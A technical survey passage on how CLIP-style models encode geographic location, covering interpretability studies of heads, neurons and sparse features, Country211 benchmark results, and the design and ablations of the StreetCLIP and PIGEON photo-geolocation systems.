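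Gandelsman and colleagues did remove the location heads, but to solve a different problem, CLIP's reliance on image backgrounds. They used Waterbirds, a test set of land bird and water bird photos pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. CLIP often mistakes a land bird over water for a water bird. They went through the descriptions of the heads by hand, marked every head that seemed to deal with geographic location or an image's setting, and replaced the contributions of those heads with averages.

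In ViT-L, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. The gain came where it should:

| Bird and background | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Water bird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Water bird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Land bird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |

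The effect was smaller in the two other models. In ViT-B, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.6% to 57.5%, compared with 52.3% when using random heads. In ViT-H, it rose from 37.2% to 43.3%, compared with 37.0% when using random heads.

So these heads carry information about surroundings that affects CLIP's answers. But the team removed the heads that distinguish types of setting, such as lakes and forests, together with those that distinguish named places, such as Thailand and Spain. The improvement may come mostly from the first kind, which includes the head that distinguishes parks from subway stations. The paper doesn't include a test of geography alone, which would remove only the second kind and then measure how well CLIP identifies the country in each photo and, as a control, the main object.

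### Neurons in a transformer

The MLP neurons are harder to study. Their direct contribution to the embedding is negligible, and many neurons encode the same concept, so others can make up for one that a researcher silences. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore followed what each neuron adds as later attention heads carry it to the class token. They call this the neuron's second-order effect. For neuron n and image I, it is

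φₙ(I) = Σₕ Σᵢ [ pᵢ(I) · αᵢₕ(I) ] · P Wₕ wₙ

where the sums run over all later heads h and all patches i. The neuron's activation on a patch is pᵢ, the attention that head h pays to that patch is αᵢₕ, and wₙ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds when active. The part in square brackets changes with the image. The rest depends only on the model's weights.

In ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers, the largest effects came from layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images. The team could replace that effect with a single direction, scaled for each image, and lose almost no accuracy on ImageNet.

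A neuron for a region such as Brazil should have both properties, but so should a neuron for snow or limousines. Each should be inactive for most photos and, when active, push the embedding towards its subject. The study did not look for places, and it lists descriptions for only eight of the roughly 3,000 neurons in one layer. The only place name among them is "svalbard", the Arctic archipelago, but that neuron's other descriptions include tents and a sleeping bag, so it looks more like a neuron for cold-weather camping than one for Svalbard.

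Most neurons also had several meanings. One of the eight responded to both yachts and convertible cars. To show that such overlaps affect the model's answers, Gandelsman and colleagues generated pictures of one thing surrounded by objects that share neurons with another. For dogs and deer, CLIP misclassified about 23% of these pictures, compared with 0.3% when the objects came from random neurons. If some neurons respond to both a country and an unrelated object, that object could cause a wrong location guess in the same way, though the team tested only animals, vehicles and traffic signs.

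The study also shows why a simple ablation could mislead. ImageNet accuracy was 52.3% when the team silenced all the neurons in layer 9 and let the later layers respond, but 29.6% when they removed only the second-order effects, so the later layers could not compensate. Silencing one Australia neuron in a transformer could therefore leave accuracy on Australian photos unchanged even if the neuron normally contributes a lot. A fair test would silence all the neurons with similar effects or measure the neuron's second-order effect directly.

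Even in the ResNet models, the neuron may not be the best unit of analysis. Their last layer feeds into several attention heads, and in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) treated each pair of a neuron and a head as a separate path. When they replaced each path's contribution with a single direction in RN50x16, a larger relative of the main 2021 model, accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 70.7%. Doing the same for whole neurons lowered accuracy to 66.9%, and using four directions per neuron brought it to only 70.0%.

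A neuron in these models can therefore contribute several related concepts. For example, one neuron responds to butterflies, and one of its paths responds specifically to butterflies on clothing. A region neuron might have separate paths for a country's flag and its landscapes, but Bu and Gandelsman give no such example. They also found that many paths still mix unrelated concepts.

One of their cases shows that finding places through words alone can mislead. The three main descriptions of neuron 2384 are "kobe", "alfa" and "redmond", two of which are city names. But the images that activate it most show routers, and the neuron has little to do with geography. Microsoft is based in Redmond, which may explain that word.

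### Directions that stand for countries

Sparse autoencoders look for directions instead of taking the model's own neurons as given. The one that Stevens and colleagues trained takes the vector x for an image patch and computes

f = ReLU( A(x − b) + d )
x̂ = B f + b

where A, B, b and d are learned. The list f has one entry per feature, and each column of B is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ resemble x while penalising large values in f, so most features stay at zero. The vectors came from layer 11 of 12 in CLIP ViT-B/16, for 100 million patches of ImageNet photos.

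Besides the features for Brazil and Germany, Stevens and colleagues describe one for the United States. It responds to a portrait of George Washington, but not to one of Louis XIV of France. The Germany feature does not respond to the Belgian flag, which has the same three colours as the German one. All the place features they describe stand for countries, and cities and landmarks appear only as examples of what activates these features.

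These comparisons are well chosen, since a feature for old portraits or for the colors black, red and yellow would fail them. But Stevens and colleagues report neither precision nor recall for the Brazil feature, so we can't tell whether it responds to images of Brazil in general or only to the country's best-known symbols.

The method does let a researcher change a feature and observe the effect. The researcher computes f, alters one entry, rebuilds the vector, adds back what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and passes the result on. When Stevens and colleagues lowered a feature for blue feathers in a photo of a blue jay, the prediction of a classifier trained on CLIP's features changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They made similar changes for yellow and red feathers, and removed sand and cars from the output of a model based on DINOv2. They did not test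 a country feature, though lowering the Brazil feature and checking whether CLIP still recognises Rio would be a small addition to the experiment.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) takes another approach, training a ViT-L/14 to have sparse features from the start. To name each feature, the researchers found which of 98,619 words and 80,000 images activate it most. The features for dogs and cats respond to photographs, abstract logos and written words, the same combination that made the 2021 neurons remarkable. The same procedure could be used to search for country features, because such a large vocabulary probably includes many place names. However, the results would describe a model whose training encouraged separate features, and the ordinary CLIP models used in geolocation systems may be organised differently.

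### How widely location is spread

A linear probe can test for geographic directions without first finding features for particular countries. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from the vectors inside several models. They sorted Flickr photos into 40 groups, such as streets, food and animals, and added a set of landmarks. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average coordinates. Probes on the large CLIP transformer averaged 0.48, and those on DINOv2-giant, which was trained only on images, averaged 0.26.

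Locatelli and colleagues tested how widely this information is spread by keeping only the numbers in each vector that the probe weighted most heavily. About 40% of the numbers were enough for nearly the full score. They call this subset compact, but it is still about 300 of CLIP's 768 numbers. The figure may overstate the spread, because the type of regression they used tends to divide weight among numbers that carry the same information. The test also covered only coordinates, and a country could have its own neuron even if latitude does not. Even so, the result fits better with the information being spread across many units than with most of it being held in a few.

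The probes for different kinds of photos also resembled one another. In the large CLIP model, the correlation between the weights for two kinds of photos averaged 0.55 for latitude and 0.59 for longitude, compared with about 0.3 in DINOv2-giant. CLIP thus represents the location of a street and the location of a meal in partly the same way. Region neurons also combine different clues to the same place, but here the shared representation is spread across many numbers.

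The same study adds evidence that captions produce geographic knowledge. It compared models trained on the same collection of images, some with captions and some without. On landmarks, a CLIP-type model with 300 million parameters reached an R² of 0.70. An image-only model of the same size reached 0.26, and an image-only model with 7 billion parameters reached 0.56. The smaller image-only model had less training, but the larger one did worse than the CLIP-type model despite using more computing power.

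Plots of the embedding can miss directions like these. *GeoMetric* (2026) plotted 18,000 photos, 3,000 from each of six continents, in two dimensions, using CLIP features after additional training for geolocation. The continents overlapped heavily, but the paper notes that the geographic information may still be present, because a two-dimensional plot shows only part of what the vectors contain.

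Locatelli and colleagues also tried to change the location a model assigns to a photo. In the chat model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they replaced the most location-related numbers in the vector for one landmark with those from another landmark's vector. In one case, the model then placed Egypt's Step Pyramid of Djoser in Rome. They tested 208 pairs of landmarks and counted a success when the model's description gave the new location but kept the original landmark's name.

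Swapping 60% of the numbers worked best, with a success rate of 11%, compared with 6% for numbers chosen at random. The new location appeared in 78% of descriptions (41% with random numbers), but the landmark's name usually disappeared. When 70% were swapped, the random choice did slightly better, at 7% to 4%. The scoring required exact wording, so it missed some near-successes, but the method clearly did not isolate location from the rest of the image.

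Landmark photos may be unsuitable for this test. A model that recognises the Eiffel Tower can get "Paris" from the tower's identity, so it may have no separate record of location to swap. A photo of an ordinary street has no landmark identity to preserve, and the model would have to infer the country from the road markings, plants and buildings.

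## How well can CLIP locate a photo with no geographic training?

Although CLIP learned from captions rather than coordinates, it can guess a photo's country by comparing the photo with one sentence per country. Radford and colleagues noticed during CLIP's development that it recognised many places, and they built a test called Country211 to measure this. The best of the original models chose correctly from a list of 211 countries and territories 34.9% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for random guessing.

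### How a sentence selects a country

The team wrote five sentences for each country, which OpenAI's *Prompts for Image Classification* lists. The first is "a photo i took in" followed by the country's name, and the others mention a visit, a home country or a photo "showing the country of" that name. The average of the five embeddings represents the country, so locating a photo takes one run of the image encoder and 211 cosine similarities, one per country.

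Most of the sentences resemble captions people write for their travel pictures, which is the kind of text CLIP saw in training. Two contain the word "country", which probably helps with names that have another meaning, such as Georgia, Jersey and Turkey.

For the ResNet models, Goh and colleagues' approximation of the match score shows how single neurons enter the comparison. With the vectors' lengths included, it is

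score ≈ xᵀWy / (|x| |y|) = (x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ) / (|x| |y|)

As before, x holds the neurons' activations, y is the text embedding, and w = Wy lists the neurons' weights for that text. Each neuron adds one term, its activation times its weight. Goh and colleagues call the approximation "somewhat extreme".

The following example, including its numbers, is invented. It has three neurons and two candidate countries, Australia and Namibia. The photo shows a red dirt road with a kangaroo warning sign.

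| Neuron | Activation | Weight for Australia | Weight for Namibia | Term for Australia | Term for Namibia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Australia | 2 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Africa | 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Sum | | | | 2.6 | 2.0 |

If the two text embeddings have the same length, dividing by the lengths does not change which country scores higher, and the guess is Australia. Suppose the image and text lengths multiply to 10. The scores are then 0.26 for Australia and 0.20 for Namibia, and at CLIP's maximum scale of 100 the probability of Australia is about 99.8%. Without the Australia neuron, the sums would be 1.0 for Australia and 2.2 for Namibia, and the guess would change to Namibia.

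So a region neuron could decide a guess on its own, but it may not usually do so. The real sum in RN50x4 has 2,560 terms, and hundreds of small ones could outweigh a large one. Goh and colleagues published the largest weights for emotion words (for "jealous", a success neuron plus a grumpy neuron), but not for countries.

A few neurons can carry a lot of information. A linear probe on ImageNet that used an average of only three neurons per class ranked the correct label in its top five for 56.4% of images. This makes it plausible that region neurons play a large role in geolocation, but a country is harder to identify than a violin or a husky, and nobody has shown that three neurons per country would work as well.

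### The Country211 test

Radford and colleagues included every country or territory that had an official country code and at least 300 photos with GPS coordinates in YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr photos. OpenAI's *The Country211 Dataset* lists 150 training, 50 validation and 100 test photos for each. The 21,100 test photos are enough to keep the sampling error of a score below one percentage point.

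Country211 has the same number of photos for each country, so the Vatican counts as much as the United States. The list also includes Antarctica, Guernsey, and both Saint-Martin and Sint Maarten, which share one small Caribbean island. Confusing those two counts as an error, even though the guess is only a few kilometres off, while placing a photo from Vladivostok in Moscow, more than 6,000 km away, counts as correct. A Country211 score therefore can't be converted into accuracy within a given distance.

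Radford and colleagues ran the test both zero-shot and with linear probes trained on the labelled photos. Both versions kept the image encoder frozen, whereas a later study of Los Angeles also tested adapted encoders.

| Model | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | 16.1% | 25.3% |
| CLIP RN50x4 | 20.2% | 30.3% |
| CLIP RN50x64 | 29.6% | 40.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 32.7% | 42.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 34.9% | 46.4% |
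| Best model from outside the CLIP paper (EfficientNet-L2) | – | 23.7% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | – | 11.7% |

CLIP's advantage is much larger on countries than on ordinary objects. With linear probes, CLIP RN50 and the ImageNet ResNet-50 score almost the same on ImageNet (73.3% and 74.3%), yet CLIP is more than twice as accurate on countries. EfficientNet-L2 beats the best CLIP model on ImageNet, 88.4% to 85.4%, but is only about half as accurate on countries, so being good at recognising objects evidently does not make a model good at recognising places.

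Captions are the most likely reason. Radford and colleagues also trained a model with a ResNet-50 encoder on CLIP's data to predict captions word for word, and its probe reached 19.0%. That is below CLIP RN50 but well above the ImageNet ResNet-50, as one would expect if models can learn geography from captions with either training method. However, the ImageNet model also saw far fewer pictures, which could explain some of the difference.

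The probes score 9 to 12 points higher than the zero-shot method, so CLIP's features contain geographic information that matching photos to country sentences misses. Some of the country names, such as "Bonaire, Saint Eustatius and Saba", are awkward and rarely appear in photo captions. The gap in scores is one reason to train CLIP further on captions that name places. StreetCLIP, a version of CLIP for geolocation, was trained this way.

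Part of the gap between the probe and zero-shot CLIP may come from the test. A territory with barely 300 geotagged photos on Flickr contributes nearly all of them to the dataset, and a few visitors may have taken most of them. If one visitor's photos end up in both the training and test sets, a probe can learn to recognise the trip instead of the country. Zero-shot CLIP avoids this problem because it doesn't use the training set.

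Radford and colleagues estimated that a linear classifier on CLIP's features needs about 32 labelled photos per country to match the zero-shot score, which CLIP achieves using country names instead of labelled photos. The median across their datasets was 5.4 labelled examples per class.

In one randomly chosen example, the correct answer was Belize, which CLIP ranked fifth, with a probability of 3.9%, behind French Guiana, Gabon, Cambodia and Guyana. All five are hot, humid places with tropical forest, so CLIP had apparently recognised the kind of landscape but not the country. Its first choice, French Guiana, is about 4,000 km from Belize, so the guess would have fallen outside even the largest standard radius, 2,500 km.

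### Had CLIP already seen the test photos?

Because Country211 and part of CLIP's training data both come from YFCC100M, the team looked for test photos that were also in the training data. CLIP's own embeddings were bad at this because two different photos of soccer balls, for example, get nearly identical embeddings. So the team trained a separate network to recognise copies of an image after cropping, resizing, compression and colour changes, and set the threshold for a match by hand.

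"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", which introduced CLIP, reports that 21.5% of the Country211 test photos had a duplicate in the training data, the largest share in any of the 35 datasets checked. RN50x64's zero-shot accuracy on all the test photos differed by only 0.2 percentage points from its accuracy on those without duplicates.

That figure dilutes the effect, because most of the photos are not duplicates. If d is the difference in accuracy between duplicates and clean photos, then

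0.215 × d = 0.2

so d is about one point. Had CLIP memorised the country of every duplicate, the overall score would have been about 15 points higher than the score on clean photos. Radford and colleagues read the captions of the duplicates and found that they often did not mention where the photo was taken. Seeing a picture of a beach captioned "best day ever" does not help CLIP to name the country.

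This is good evidence that the zero-shot score does not depend on memorised copies, but some doubt remains. The researchers could not check how many duplicates their detector missed among 400 million images. The duplicates may also have been harder to locate than the other photos, which would hide some benefit from memorisation. And a copy detector does not look for other photos of the same street or from the same trip, whose captions might well name the place.

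Another experiment distinguishes between what CLIP learned from Flickr pictures and what it learned from their captions. The team trained one RN50 model only on the YFCC100M photos with English titles or descriptions, and another on a sample of the same size from CLIP's full training data.

| Training data for RN50 | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| About 15 million YFCC100M pairs | 5.2% | 23.1% |
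| Equally large sample of CLIP's data | 5.3% | 17.3% |
| All 400 million pairs | 16.1% | 25.3% |

Training on Flickr photos gave the model better features for recognising countries in other Flickr photos, but did not make it better at naming those countries. This fits the finding that the duplicates' captions often leave out the location. The model seems to need far fewer captions to learn what places look like than to learn their names. With the full data, which is about 27 times as large, zero-shot accuracy roughly tripled, while probe accuracy was only 2 points higher than with the Flickr data and 8 points higher than with the mixed sample.

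### Copying the location of the most similar photo

Country211 was new, so Radford and colleagues also tested CLIP on the 237 photos of IM2GPS to compare it with earlier systems. That test requires coordinates, which CLIP does not produce, so they compared each test photo's embedding with those of one million photos with known locations and used the coordinates of the closest match as the guess. This method isn't zero-shot because it depends on the located photos, but the encoder itself had no geographic training.

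CLIP placed 43.0% of the photos within 200 km, compared with 16% for the original IM2GPS system. Both systems copied the location of the closest match, but IM2GPS had more than six times as many reference photos, so the improvement must come from CLIP's features.

The paper also lists PlaNet and three later systems. Deep-Ret+ searches for similar photos using features trained for geolocation, CPlaNet combines several divisions of the map, and ISNs uses separate networks for indoor, natural and urban scenes. The numbers of located photos come from Georgia Tech's *Geolocation*, a 2026 lecture by James Hays, who co-created IM2GPS.

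| System | Located photos | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISNs | 5 million | 16.9% | 43.0% | 51.9% | 66.7% | 80.2% |
| CPlaNet | 30 million | 16.5% | 37.1% | 46.4% | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| CLIP | 1 million | 13.9% | 32.9% | 43.0% | 62.0% | 79.3% |
| Deep-Ret+ | 28 million | 14.4% | 33.3% | 47.7% | 61.6% | 73.4% |
| PlaNet | 91 million | 8.4% | 24.5% | 37.6% | 53.6% | 71.3% |

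CLIP did better than PlaNet at every radius with about a ninetieth as many geotagged photos. However, that count overstates CLIP's advantage because it excludes the 400 million captioned pictures its encoder was trained on. The test set is also so small that many of the differences could be due to chance. The 95% interval around CLIP's 43.0%, for example, runs from about 37% to 49%.

CLIP matches the best specialised systems at 2,500 km but falls 10 points behind ISNs at 25 km. One possible explanation is that captions often name a country or a famous city but rarely a suburb, so they gave CLIP little information about finer differences in location. Another is the small reference collection, which would reduce accuracy most at short range because a guess can only be as close as the nearest reference photo. The test cannot separate these explanations, but repeating it with 30 million reference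 photos would help.

### Scores since 2021

These results are for models from 2021, and newer encoders trained on captions name countries much more accurately. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a family of models from Meta that, like CLIP, learn by matching pictures with text. The largest scored 57.6% on Country211 zero-shot (without using any of the labelled training photos), 11 points above the best linear probe in the CLIP paper.

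| Encoder | Parameters in the image encoder | Country211, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels (2021) | 0.3 billion | 34.9% |
| SigLIP2-L/16 | 0.3 billion | 31.6% |
| Perception Encoder L | 0.3 billion | 45.6% |
| SigLIP2-g-opt | 1.1 billion | 40.1% |
| EVA 18B | 17.5 billion | 43.1% |
| Perception Encoder G | 1.9 billion | 57.6% |

Size explains only part of this. EVA 18B has nine times as many parameters as the largest Perception Encoder but scores 14 points lower. Google's SigLIP2-L/16 beats the 2021 CLIP model on ImageNet (83.1% to 76.2%) but does slightly worse on countries. SigLIP2-g-opt comes within half a point of the largest Perception Encoder on ImageNet but trails it by more than 17 points on countries.

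The training data probably matters more. Bolya and colleagues used 5.4 billion pairs selected with MetaCLIP, a method that imitates OpenAI's query list and its limit on pairs per query. The limit should preserve captions about small countries that would otherwise be lost among billions of product photos. Bolya and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their models also differ from the others in training method and image resolution. Their 22 million training videos contributed little to the result, because the largest model already scored 57.3% before video training.

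## How do StreetCLIP and PIGEON turn an image into a place?

Zero-shot CLIP returns the name of a country rather than coordinates. Two systems from Stanford University, StreetCLIP and PIGEON, build on it. StreetCLIP also chooses among sentences, but after further training on captions that name places. PIGEON adds a map of geocells and a search through known photos, and returns coordinates. Lukas Haas, Silas Alberti and Michal Skreta worked on both as graduate students. In *Artificial intelligence can find your location in photos, worrying privacy experts*, Brumfiel (2023) traces PIGEON to a class project and to the students' shared hobby, GeoGuessr.

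### StreetCLIP: captions made from coordinates

People often leave the location out of their captions, which limits what CLIP can learn about places from them. In *Learning Generalized Zero-Shot Learners for Open-Domain Image Geolocalization*, Haas, Alberti and Skreta (2023) generated captions that always include the location. They obtained 275,000 locations from GeoGuessr and collected four Street View images at each, covering the full circle around the camera, for a total of 1.1 million images. They used Nominatim, an open-source service, to convert each location's coordinates into a town, region and country, then inserted these into a template sentence to make the caption.

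The caption names all three levels because many towns share a name, and because captions for towns in the same country then share some words. The model can use this overlap to learn what the towns' streets have in common.

Haas and colleagues started from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, the best of the original CLIP models on Country211, and continued CLIP's usual training, which matches images with captions. Every caption followed the same template, so only the place names differed. The model therefore had to use clues to the location to find the right caption, whereas in ordinary CLIP training a dog in the picture may be enough.

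The captions in each batch work like a list of candidates in zero-shot classification. Because the list changes from batch to batch, the model learns to choose among whatever places it is given, and it can later handle names that were not in its training captions. However, each batch had only 32 images, compared with 32,768 in CLIP's original training. The images came from 101 countries and territories, so most of the wrong captions in a batch named a different country. Recognising the country was usually enough to pick the right caption, so training did little to teach the model to distinguish towns in the same country.

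### Choosing a country, then a city

To locate a photo, StreetCLIP makes two zero-shot choices:

1. It compares the photo with one sentence for each of 193 countries, such as "A Street View photo in Peru", and picks the best match. The United States is split into its states.
2. It compares the photo with one sentence for each of the 30 largest cities in that country or state, and returns the coordinates of the best match.

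Splitting the choice avoids confusion between cities with the same name, such as London in England and London in Canada. But the second step can't correct a mistake in the first, and the system can only choose from at most about 7,300 cities. If a photo shows a village 100 km from the nearest of these cities, the guess will be off by at least 100 km, even if the model recognises the village.

Haas and colleagues ran the same procedure with the original CLIP model, which shows what the new captions added. They also compared both models with TransLocator, a 2022 system trained on more than four million Flickr photos with known locations.

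| Test set and system | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IM2GPS: original CLIP | 27.0% | 42.2% | 71.7% | 86.9% |
| IM2GPS: StreetCLIP | 28.3% | 45.1% | 74.7% | 88.2% |
| IM2GPS: TransLocator | 48.1% | 64.6% | 75.6% | 86.7% |
| IM2GPS3k: original CLIP | 19.5% | 34.0% | 60.0% | 78.1% |
| IM2GPS3k: StreetCLIP | 22.4% | 37.4% | 61.3% | 80.4% |
| IM2GPS3k: TransLocator | 31.1% | 46.7% | 58.9% | 80.1% |

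StreetCLIP beat the best earlier results in three of the eight comparisons, all at radii of 750 km or more. In two of those three, the original CLIP model also beat TransLocator, so most of the gain came from CLIP and the two-step procedure. The new captions added 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points. On IM2GPS, which has 237 photos, 1.3 points is only three photos. But the captions improved results at every radius on both test sets, even though the model was trained on Street View images and tested on ordinary snapshots.

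At short range StreetCLIP did much worse than TransLocator, partly because it can only answer with a city and partly because the candidate sentences include no landmarks, which are common in tourists' photos. The original CLIP model shows a similar trade-off on IM2GPS. Names are apparently better than reference photos for finding the right part of the world, but worse for finding the right town. Choosing a country and a city placed 27.0% of the photos within 25 km and 71.7% within 750 km, while copying the location of the most similar photo placed 32.9% and 62.0%.

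StreetCLIP's features also contain more geography than its choice of sentences reveals. *X Marks the Spot* (Wei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lists StreetCLIP's results on OpenStreetView-5M, a collection of about five million street-level photos. Zero-shot, StreetCLIP named the right country for 38.4% of the test photos. A system that instead used its features to search the training photos for a match got the country right for 73.4%. The best systems of 2026 reach about 83%.

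Wei and colleagues use StreetCLIP as one of two frozen encoders in their system. In a smaller version of that system, country accuracy was 81.0% with StreetCLIP alone, 77.7% with the image-only model DINOv3 alone, and 82.6% with both, so each contributes something the other lacks.

Anyone can download StreetCLIP's weights and use them for non-commercial purposes. geolocal's *Model Card for StreetCLIP* discourages using the model to locate people's private photos. The card also says the training data did not include India or China, but the paper lists both as training countries. It is therefore unclear whether a test on Indian streets would show how StreetCLIP performs on a country absent from its training data.

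### PIGEON: captions about more than the place

The three students developed PIGEON with Chelsea Finn, who taught the class. The paper appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2024. PIGEON takes four Street View images from one spot, facing 90 degrees apart, and processes them in stages.

The first stage adapts the same CLIP model with generated captions, as in StreetCLIP. Haas and colleagues added four kinds of information to the place names: the climate, the month, the camera's compass direction and the side of the road people drive on. A caption might combine the name of a South African province with "This photo was taken in December." The system samples such sentences and joins them.

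The month is included because the model might otherwise learn that snow always means a place near the poles, when it could also mean Ohio in January. The compass direction probably teaches the model to use sunlight. At midday the sun is in the south across most of the Northern Hemisphere and in the north across most of the Southern, so shadows indicate the hemisphere when the camera's direction is known.

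PIGEON uses the captions only during training. It locates a photo without comparing it to any text, so unlike StreetCLIP, it does not depend on how well the text encoder represents a town's name.

### Drawing the geocells

PlaNet had divided the map into rectangular cells, whose edges can cut through a city or put two countries in the same cell. PIGEON's cells follow administrative borders, because road markings and signs often change there, and because many borders run along rivers or mountain ranges. Haas and colleagues built them as follows:

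1. Start with the smallest districts in a public database of administrative borders.
2. Merge neighbouring districts until each cell contains a minimum number of training locations. Keep to the borders of larger regions where possible, and never merge across a national border.
3. In cells with too many locations, use a clustering algorithm called OPTICS to find places where the locations lie close together.
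4. Turn a large cluster into a cell of its own, as long as both it and the remainder keep enough locations. The new cell covers every point on the map that is closer to a location in the cluster than to any other location. Areas defined by the nearest point in this way are called Voronoi cells.
5. Repeat the clustering with other settings until no more useful splits turn up.

This procedure produced 2,203 cells. In Vienna, for example, it cut a small cell out of a larger one covering the city. Each cell contains an average of about 45 of the 100,000 training locations. If the cells covered all land outside Antarctica, the average cell would be a little smaller than Latvia, so even the right cell leaves a large area to search.

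To choose a cell, PIGEON averages the embeddings of the four images into one vector e and passes it through a linear layer. Cell i has its own list of weights wᵢ and a constant bᵢ, and its probability is

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ · e + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · e + bⱼ)

PIGEON trains a linear probe with 2,203 classes on top of an adapted encoder, which stays frozen. Averaging the four embeddings worked better than combining them with attention or extra transformer layers.

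### Giving credit for near misses

A classifier usually learns from labels of 1 for the right class and 0 for all the others. The loss then depends only on the probability of the right class, so a guess in the next valley costs as much as one on another continent. PIGEON's labels take distance into account:

yᵢ = exp(−(dᵢ − d_true) / τ)

Here dᵢ is the distance from the photo's true location to the centre of cell i, and d_true is the distance to the centre of its own cell. The constant τ, which is 75 km, sets how quickly the label shrinks with distance. The loss for a location is

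L = −Σᵢ yᵢ log pᵢ

Suppose a photo was taken 30 km from the centre of its own cell, and 105 km and 330 km from the centres of two other cells. If these were the only cells, the loss would be lowest when the predicted probabilities were proportional to the labels.

| Cell | Distance to its centre | Label | Best probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photo's own | 30 km | exp(0) = 1 | 72% |
| Nearby | 105 km | exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 | 27% |
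| Further away | 330 km | exp(−4) ≈ 0.018 | 1% |

The model thus learns which cells are close to one another, which ordinary labels would never tell it.

The formula can also favour a neighbouring cell over the right one. A photo near the edge of a large rural cell might be 200 km from that cell's centre but only 125 km from the centre of the next. The neighbour's label would then be exp(1), or about 2.7, and the model would learn to prefer it. This makes sense if the aim is a small distance error, but less so if the aim is to name the country and a national border separates the cells. The labels also do not have to add up to 1, so a photo from a city with many small cells counts for more in training than one from an area with a few large cells.

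### From a cell to a point

A simple system would now answer with the middle of the most probable cell. PIGEON instead keeps the five most probable cells and compares the new image with the training photos in each. The photos are already grouped into clusters by location, and each cluster has an average embedding. In each of the five cells, PIGEON finds the cluster whose average is closest to the new embedding. It then combines this distance, δₖ for cell k, with the cell's probability:

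scoreₖ = pₖ · exp(−δₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−δⱼ / T)

The constant T, set to 1.6, controls how much the visual comparison counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that PIGEON gives a cell in Chile a probability of 0.40 and one in Argentina 0.35, and that their closest clusters are at distances of 9 and 8. The visual comparison then gives Chile a weight of 0.35 and Argentina 0.65. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives scores of 0.14 and 0.23, so PIGEON picks Argentina, although Chile had the higher initial probability.

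Within the winning cluster, PIGEON picks the training location with the most similar embedding and returns its coordinates, so the answer is always one of the 100,000 training locations. This limits accuracy at short range. If those locations were scattered at random over all land outside Antarctica, the nearest one to any point would be about 18 km away on average. The real distance is shorter because Street View covers only part of that land, but there will often be no training location within 1 km of the right answer.

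### What each part adds

Haas and colleagues tested PIGEON on 5,000 Street View locations that they had kept out of training. It identified the correct country for 92.0% of them, with a median error of 44 km, and placed 40.4% within 25 km. This was impressive for 2023, but PIGEON could rarely find the right street, placing only 5.4% of the locations within 1 km.

Brumfiel reports a country accuracy of 95%. That is close to the 94.5% of guesses that fell within 750 km, so someone may have confused the two measures.

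The team also removed the components one after another. The table shows the results in reverse order, starting with the simplest version and adding one component per row.

| Version | Right country | Median error | Within 25 km | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder and linear layer, one image | 72.1% | 148.0 km | 24.1% | 1.3% |
| + distance-based labels | 74.7% | 131.1 km | 24.2% | 0.9% |
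| + four-image panorama | 87.6% | 60.8 km | 32.5% | 1.1% |
| + training CLIP's last layer | 87.9% | 61.8 km | 32.7% | 1.1% |
| + predicting climate, month and other data | 88.0% | 60.6 km | 33.2% | 1.2% |
| + cells based on borders and clusters | 89.4% | 55.5 km | 34.5% | 1.2% |
| + captions | 91.1% | 50.0 km | 35.0% | 1.3% |
| + comparison with known photos | 91.8% | 45.5 km | 39.9% | 4.8% |
| + freezing the last layer again (final PIGEON) | 92.0% | 44.4 km | 40.4% | 5.4% |

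The panorama accounts for about two thirds of the total reduction in median error and a similar share of the gain in country accuracy. If one photo shows a blank wall, a photo of one of the other three directions may show a shop sign or a mountain. People who post a picture online rarely supply the other three directions, so PIGEON's headline figures are too optimistic for those pictures. The best single-image version in the table has a median error of 131 km, though it lacks the captions and the search through known photos.

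Comparing the image with known photos raises the share of PIGEON's guesses within 1 km of the true location from 1.3% to 4.8%, but hardly changes how often it finds the right country. The distance-based labels cut the mean error by 113 km, mostly by preventing guesses that are very far off, but they slightly reduce the share of guesses within 1 km.

The order of the steps affects how useful each part appears. In this table the captions reduce the median error by only 5.5 km, but the version without them could still adapt CLIP's last layer to geography. Haas and colleagues also changed only the captions, keeping the rest of the final system the same.

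| Captions | Median error | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 km | 4.5% | 36.2% | 93.2% |
| Place names only, as in StreetCLIP | 49.4 km | 4.6% | 38.5% | 94.3% |
| Place names, climate, month, direction and driving side | 44.4 km | 5.4% | 40.4% | 94.5% |

In this test the captions reduce the error by 13.4 km, or 23%. More than a third of that reduction comes from the sentences that describe something other than the place's name. A location's coordinates already determine its climate and driving side, so these sentences add no information about the location beyond what the place names provide. They probably help by pointing the model towards things it can see. Given only the name "Gauteng", the model has to work out what is typical of the province, while a sentence about left-hand traffic applies to every road in dozens of countries.

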